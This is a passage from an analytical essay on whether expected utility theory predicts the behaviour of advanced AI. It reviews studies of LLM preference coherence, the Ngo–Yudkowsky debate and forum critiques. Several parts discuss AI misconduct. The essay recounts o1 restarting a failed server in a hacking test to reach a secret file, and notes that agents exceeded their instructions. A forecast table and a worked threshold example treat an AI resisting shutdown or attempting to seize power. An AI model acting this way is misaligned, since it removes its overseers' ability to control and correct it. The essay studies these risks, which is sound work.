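Several of these tests build on Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore assumed that an outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a variance σ², so that

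P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a circle.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test closer to expected utility theory. They asked models to compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes, and checked whether each lottery's utility matched the average utility of its prizes. The mismatch shrank as models became more capable, both for these lotteries and for uncertain events such as elections, where the models had to judge the odds themselves.

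This is more relevant to the coherence argument than an absence of circular preferences, but it isn't quite a test of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. We worked out Ruth's utilities from the gambles she would accept, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimated a model's utilities from how often it picks one outcome over another. A perfect expected-utility maximiser could show a mismatch if those frequencies were a poor measure of its utilities. A shrinking mismatch is therefore encouraging for the theory, but the models might still make Allais's choices.

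Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". But a model could answer consistently only because it has learned from human writing which things people usually consider better. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models rank things similarly because their training data overlap.

If the rankings are real values, they should also guide what models do when they aren't choosing between two labelled options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested its rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. A ranking that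 predicts answers to a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will work for.

### When the question changes

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to give a language model a GARP test. The researchers got near-perfect scores from GPT-3.5, then caused them to drop sharply. In each test, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices each time. They ran the test 100 times for each of four kinds of choice: money in two risky accounts, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They also gave the tasks to 347 Americans.

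The researchers then changed how they presented the choices. In one version they stated prices the other way round, so that "1 point = 2 units" became "0.5 points = 1 unit". In another, GPT-3.5 had to pick from 11 possible divisions instead of naming its own. The table gives the average CCEI, where 1 means no violations.

| | Risk | Now or later | Self or stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original version | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
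| GPT-3.5, original version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reversed | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

People's scores also fell in the new versions, but by less. In the original version, GPT-3.5 looked like an expected-utility maximiser. Expected utility requires a weight of 0.5 on the better of two equally likely outcomes, and GPT-3.5's choices implied a weight of 0.508, compared with 0.618 for people. Chen and colleagues didn't estimate these weights for the other versions, because they could no longer tell whether the choices fitted any utility function. They speculate that in an unfamiliar format the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

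GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and later models seem less sensitive to how questions are presented. The rankings of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the question.

The order of the options still mattered in close cases. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forces a choice, and they averaged each model's answers over both orders. This made their predictions more accurate, so the interpretation may well be right. But averaging hides an inconsistency that would affect anyone who asks the question only once.

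Rewording a question is a fairly mild test because its substance stays the same. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that a model's values should carry over to new cases as well as fit a utility function on a fixed list of preferences. Suppose a model prefers funding a library to funding a swimming pool. If we make the library smaller step by step, the model may switch to the pool, but it shouldn't keep switching back and forth. The researchers systematically varied other statements and found current models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size.

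The role a user assigns to a model can also affect how coherent its choices are. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced how well their choices satisfied GARP.

In these data, more capable models tend to rank options more consistently when the experimenter fixes the options and the format. The trend is weaker when we exclude models that favour options by their position, and it is much less certain that larger models are more consistent when the substance of the question changes. Letting a model think before it answers may also improve consistency more than making it larger.

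### The same task again

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model makes the same mistake each time or a different one. The researchers, several of them connected with the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether future systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting haphazardly. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

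Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and each model below attempts the question twice.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
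| Model 2 | 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Model 3 | 9, 12 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |

Model 3 is by far the most accurate, and its answers vary less than Model 2's. But it has the highest error-incoherence, because almost all of its remaining error is random.

Hägele and colleagues applied measures like this to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about risky AI behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about longer, and on programming tasks where they took more actions.

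Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain why longer attempts had higher error-incoherence. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts still had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. So on hard questions, larger models reduced their systematic errors at least as fast as their random ones, which is an improvement even if error-incoherence rose.

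Averaging many answers to the same question reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini, the variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over several attempts. Telling models to reason for longer also lowered error-incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This can be consistent with the finding about long attempts, because an attempt that runs unusually long may have gone wrong along the way.

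Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Critics objected that this goes well beyond the data. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the researchers switched between their technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. One of the researchers replied that the term "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description of what they had studied, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

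The critics are right about the definition. A chess player who loses ten games through ten different blunders makes very inconsistent errors, but she was trying to win every time. We can't tell from the random part of a model's error whether the model has a goal, or whether it would pursue that goal dangerously if it made fewer mistakes.

Two other posts criticised the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results can't support conclusions about the models, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would predict the same results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but objects that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

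The researchers mention another limit of their experiments. They think the goals used to train models for these tasks matched what people wanted fairly well. If developers train a system on the wrong goal, greater capability could remove its random errors so that it pursues that goal more reliably. The experiments therefore can't rule out the kind of failure that worries Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

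Repeatability does not consistently rise or fall as models become more capable. Larger models make fewer errors, but whether the remaining errors are more or less random depends on the task. Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, so their results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### One aim over a long task

Steady pursuit of one aim matters most for the coherence argument, but the studies above provide the least evidence about it. In the experiment that comes closest to testing it, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps. That may also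 be true of commercial systems, but these models only had to copy one simple procedure and had no training in recovering from their own mistakes.

They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This fits Bales's suggestion that more intelligent agents have more preferences to reconcile. But a worm may look coherent because we know of only a few things it does. A large company may look less coherent because it pursues hundreds of projects at once, yet it is much better than the worm at achieving its goals.

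Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o-mini's preferences drifted as it read through a long software task. The utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes barely changed over ten checkpoints. So a model's answers can stay stable while it reads a lot of unrelated text, but this doesn't show that it would keep working towards any of those outcomes.

Outside these experiments, AI agents in 2026 have pursued tasks persistently and gone beyond their instructions. This is evidence that they pursue goals, but not that their preferences satisfy the axioms. To find out whether agents are becoming more consistent in pursuing goals, researchers would have to give successive models the same long tasks, change the circumstances partway through, and check whether each model keeps working towards the same result. The studies described here didn't do this, so they don't establish a trend in either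 direction.

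## Has expected utility theory earned its place in forecasts about powerful minds?

Measurements of today's AI systems don't settle how closely more capable ones will fit expected utility theory, so a forecaster who relies on the theory needs another reason to trust it. For most theories, that reason is a record of surprising predictions that came true. In 2021 Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether expected utility theory has such a record.

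### The moon landing as evidence

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in a long text chat that they later published. Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains on the savanna, where skill at rocketry gave no advantage, yet the same brains got people to the moon.

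He thinks this was possible because the pattern behind human competence is simple. People value some outcomes more than others and think some ways of achieving them are more likely to work, and they combine the two when deciding where to put their effort. A pattern that simple can carry over to problems unlike any our ancestors faced.

Apollo is good evidence that a mind shaped by one set of problems can pursue a distant goal in a completely new setting. It is much weaker evidence for expected utility theory, because engineers who violate the theory by making Allais's choices can still build a rocket. NASA also didn't rely on explicit probabilities. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), by NASA's Michael Stamatelatos, reports that an early calculation gave Apollo a very low chance of success, and that this result discouraged the agency from making such calculations until after the Challenger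 disaster in 1986.

Yudkowsky replies that expected utility is present wherever something gives relative weights to possible futures, even if no one puts numbers on them. But the engineers could still have reached the moon if their unspoken weights had followed prospect theory.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post, cites human evolution as strong evidence against picturing minds as maximisers of a fixed goal. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. This is evidence that a selection process needn't produce a mind that wants what the process selects for. But someone who values all three could still trade them off consistently, so having many values doesn't by itself conflict with expected utility.

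### Predictions that look like common sense

Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made, not whether utility was a useful abstraction in general. Yudkowsky replied that it makes many, but they look like common sense because people had already noticed the same things without it. His examples were that people want some things more than others, that they prefer plans likely to get them what they want most, and that if a regulation stops them from making money in one way, they will look for another.

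Yudkowsky compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Nobody finds that impressive, because everyone knew it already. But he thinks people who dismiss the prediction forget that, without evolution, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills.

That is a fair point against anyone who thinks old facts can't support a theory, but how much they support it depends on the alternative. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If E is some fact about people, then

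odds on theory 1 over theory 2 after learning E = odds before × P(E if theory 1 is true) / P(E if theory 2 is true).

People prefer options that are more likely to get them what they want. This would be very unlikely if minds wanted things at random, so it strongly favours expected utility theory over that theory. But prospect theory also implies this preference. If both theories make it certain, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. To favour expected utility theory over prospect theory, we need facts on which they disagree, and in experiments on lotteries those facts mostly favoured prospect theory.

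Ngo worried that people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know. A flexible theory can fit almost any past data, especially when its supporters decide what it implies after seeing the results. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only when people derive the implications badly, and that correct derivations from different theories don't fit the past equally well. Ngo agreed, but said their dispute was over whether Yudkowsky had derived his forecasts correctly. Advance predictions are useful because they let us test a theory without having to trust whoever derived its implications.

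Ngo also expected a deep theory to help explain things in areas where no one expected it to apply. Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction that came from the notion of probability, and Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could cite every algorithm that uses expected utility, though he thought that would be too easy. Ngo considered such cases better than nothing, but still unsatisfying.

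A reader of the exchange suggested reinforcement learning as a stronger example. Many of its methods use the Bellman equation, which in a simple form is

V(s) = r(s) + the highest expected V(s′) that any available action offers.

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, r(s) is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. A program can start with random values, adjust them until they satisfy the equation, and then choose the best action in every state. DeepMind trained a neural network in roughly this way to play Atari games. Its success is evidence that expected utility is a good basis for designing a machine, but the coherence argument depends on a different claim, that machines will come to fit the theory even if their designers don't build it in.

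Yudkowsky predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will, by default, roughly multiply the value of outcomes by their likelihood when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans. In 2021 this couldn't satisfy Ngo, who wanted predictions that had already come true. Later results from Mazeika and colleagues on how language models value lotteries are evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, but those models were answering questions about hypothetical outcomes and had no resources to divide.

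### Is the theory more like gravity or more like arithmetic?

In a later comment, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's law of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers confirmed it by using it to find Neptune. Probability theory, like calculus, is mathematics, so nobody expects it to yield that kind of discovery. Someone who doubted Newton's account of the planets should have asked whether they really move as his equations imply, rather than asking for proof that calculus is powerful. Yudkowsky thinks we should likewise ask how we know that a real mind will come close to the mathematical abstraction.

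This helpful distinction matches the one between the theorem and the predictive claim, but the predictive claim still needs testing. Arithmetic guarantees that two drops of water and two more make four drops, but not that there will still be four after you pour them into a glass. Whether advanced AI systems will meet the theorem's conditions is likewise an empirical question.

Ngo replied that we first need to ask whether expected utility means anything definite outside the settings mathematicians designed it for. It is well defined when someone has listed the outcomes, probabilities and options. Applied to a neural network or a person, it may be no more than a suggestive metaphor. He gave the exaggerated example of explaining the economy with fluid dynamics, on the grounds that money flows and markets can be turbulent. This explanation would be hard to refute because it is unclear what it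 rules out.

Vague concepts can still be valuable, as Ngo himself says in Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. When the industrial revolution began, people had no precise concept of energy, yet the revolution was largely an increase in how much energy they could harness. Perhaps "goal" and "utility" will become precise in the same way. Until they do, forecasts that rely on them can't be as certain as the theorems. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He told Ngo that his forecasts about AI were less certain than the thermodynamic claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

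### Health points

Ngo's best-known comparison comes from a comment on Katja Grace's 2021 essay for AI Impacts. Characters in many games have "health points". A sword might take 5 of a warrior's 20 points, and he dies when he has none left. One could prove theorems about such games, for instance that more points are never worse. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so it may seem that they must have health points too.

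Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, answered that this could be a great discovery. Suppose someone proved that doctors deciding which patients to treat first should act as if every patient had a number of health points. Doctors could then make better decisions, even if nobody had fully defined "damage".

Ngo agreed that the numbers might help with such decisions, as utilities do in economics. But he thought they would be useless or worse for designing an artificial liver. The designer needs to know about cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, and an instruction to build the liver with the most health points would distract her. He suspected that AI researchers make the same mistake when they use an AI's utility function to reason about how to design it, because they neglect concepts, instincts and desires, and how these work together.

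A utility function that summarised an AI's past choices might help us guess its next choice in a familiar setting. It would be a little like the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's consciousness from 3 to 15. Doctors can recognise danger from a falling score, but a surgeon can't use it to locate the bleeding. Similarly, to predict what the AI will do in a new setting, we may need to know how it produced its past choices. A robot that seeks the red room and one that always turns left can have the same record if the red room has always been on the left.

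Ngo's comparison is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's forecasts than to using utility functions to design an AI. An engineer designing an AI needs to know its parts, but a forecaster may not. You can predict that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing how it works, and Yudkowsky wants to make this kind of prediction.

### Do bacteria waste energy?

John Wentworth, who was on Yudkowsky's side in this dispute, made a prediction that biologists could check. Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, which is useful when the supply of each varies. If making B uses up energy, a cell that runs both reactions at once ends up with the same substances but less energy, just as the academic who paid the dean ended up with the same contract but less money. Wentworth predicted that cells will avoid this waste across their whole network of reactions. If he is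 right, it should be possible to give each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

For example, suppose A is worth 5 and a unit of energy is worth 1. Making B uses one unit of A and one of energy, so it makes sense only if B is worth at least 6. Turning B back into A makes sense only if B is worth at most 5. No value for B satisfies both conditions, so a cell that fits the theory won't run both reactions at once.

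Wentworth hadn't seen any results on this, but biologists had been using a closely related method for years. In flux balance analysis, they list a cell's known reactions and calculate the rates that would make it grow fastest:

maximise c·v, subject to S·v = 0 and limits on each rate.

Here v is the list of reaction rates, c picks out growth, and S records how much of each substance every reaction makes or uses. The condition S·v = 0 means that the cell uses up each internal substance as fast as it makes it. Every problem of this form has "shadow prices", which measure how much extra growth one more unit of each substance would allow. In the best solution, the cell does not run any reaction that it could switch off and that loses value at these prices. So a cell that grows as fast as the model allows will behave as Wentworth predicted.

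Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson tested such a model in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution to achieve in silico predicted optimal growth* (2002). Bacteria fed only glycerol at first grew more slowly than the model predicted. After evolving on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations, they grew at roughly the predicted rate. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same result.

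This is the sort of success that Ngo was asking for, since the researchers calculated the growth rate before the bacteria reached it. But the bacteria were inefficient until selection had acted on them in that environment. The researchers also had to assume that the cell maximised growth. In 2007, Robert Schuetz, Lars Kuepfer and Uwe Sauer compared 11 possible objectives for *E. coli* under six conditions, and found that none predicted the reaction rates best in all six.

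Cells also run some cycles that look wasteful. In a 2005 review, Sauer and Bernhard Eikmanns described how several kinds of bacteria convert one substance into another and back at the same time, which burns energy. Wentworth had allowed for exceptions, because a cell may spend energy to respond quickly to changes or to hold a concentration steady. He predicted that when biologists investigate apparent waste, they will usually find an overlooked benefit.

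One commenter worried that no result could then count against the theory. Wentworth answered that finding no hidden benefit would count heavily against it. Another commenter compared the case to an engine that seems to break the laws of thermodynamics, where physicists would first look for a hidden source of energy. Looking for a hidden benefit is reasonable if such searches sometimes succeed, and in biology they have. Fast-growing *E. coli* releases acetate, which it could have burned for more energy. Markus Basan and colleagues (2015) explained that getting energy this way requires making less protein than burning the food completely, so a fast-growing cell gains more than it loses.

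Bacteria can therefore support one part of Yudkowsky's view, that strong and steady selection removes waste, but they give less support to the rest. Wentworth acknowledged that his main example involved only utility, not probabilities. To test expected utility, he suggested examining an organism's stored resources, such as fat. The value of the store should be a consistently weighted average of its values in the possible futures, but he only sketched this test. A bacterium can also be very efficient without planning anything, so this kind of efficiency is no sign that a system will seek power.

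### The dispute since 2021

The argument about the theorems continued on the same forums. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* called coherence arguments "a moderately important part of the basic case" for existential risk from AI, and argued that an error in them had gone uncorrected for over a decade. The question was still open in June 2024, when a user called sunwillrise posted "What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?", which is listed on the forum page *Coherence Arguments*.

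Forum users also disagreed about what to learn from AI systems that seemed harmless. Believers in the argument can say those systems weren't yet capable enough for it to apply. One commenter replied that the harmlessness of 2024's systems was evidence both that they fell short of general intelligence and that general intelligence needn't be dangerous. That seems right, and how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion depends on what people had predicted beforehand for systems at that level of capability.

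Yudkowsky's public case no longer depends much on the theorems, and someone who rejects every money-pump argument could still find it persuasive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at many hard tasks will make it act as if it wants things, because persistence and finding ways around obstacles help with almost any task. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o1 model was given a hacking test, but the server it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a way to start the server itself and got the secret file in the process.

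In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the pessimists had mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thought they assumed that an AI would single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that real models were psychologically much more complex. He still took the danger seriously, because some AI systems might combine intelligence and persistence with behaviour that people can't control. He didn't think anyone needed a theory of all minds to recognise that danger.

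Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that scores outcomes by 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples has as much use for resources as one that cares only about paperclips, and writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. He is right about the number of goals, but Amodei also doubted that AI systems pursue their goals by working out which actions have the best consequences. Adding more terms to a utility function doesn't answer that doubt.

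In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI systems to become less psychologically complex as they become more capable, much as human experts get closer to optimal play in their own field. He also argues that an AI needn't judge actions by their consequences to want power, because one that tried to be virtuous or followed rules might also conclude that it should become more powerful. If he is right, the forecast of power-seeking doesn't depend on expected utility, though it does depend on which virtues or rules the AI has.

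In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter imagined a programming agent that understands that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software. It writes the code without attempting a takeover, because training has shaped it to do the things that produce good code, not to maximise the probability that the software exists. Human experts often work this way, responding to familiar situations with trained habits instead of calculating consequences. A critic replied that we can learn less from ordinary experts than from fierce competition with few limits, where people who do calculate consequences can win far more than others. Even if he is right about the winners, we don't know whether developers will train AI systems under such conditions.

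### Which forecasts need the theory?

Some forecasts about powerful AI need much less than expected utility:

| Forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|
| If people block an AI's route to its target, it will look for another | The AI pursues an outcome competently |
| An AI will resist being switched off before it finishes a task | The same, and it cares more about finishing than about letting people stop it |
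| An AI will trade one good for another at consistent rates | Its choices fit a single utility function |
| An AI won't keep a gap in its ranking of being shut down today or tomorrow | Capable agents come to have complete preferences |
| An AI will take a risky chance of power whenever the expected utility is higher | It satisfies all four axioms, and we know enough about its utilities and beliefs |

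The first two forecasts cover much of what worries people about AI, and the moon landing and o1's behaviour in the hacking test are relevant evidence for them. A forecaster who relies only on these two forecasts doesn't need the theorems, but still has to argue that training will produce systems that care about outcomes in this way. The fourth forecast matters for safety research because Thornley's proposal for machines that people can switch off depends on such gaps lasting.

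The choice of theory makes the most difference to the last forecast. Suppose an AI could try to seize power, and its utilities are 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.3 for continuing to cooperate with people. An expected-utility maximiser will make the attempt if its chance of success is above 30%. An AI that followed Buchak's theory, with the same utilities and r(p) = p², would value the attempt at p² and make it only if its chance of success were above about 55%.

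If an AI were almost certain to succeed, both theories would predict that it would try. Their predictions differ when its chances are middling, which is also when people could still change its decision by making failure more likely or cooperation more attractive.
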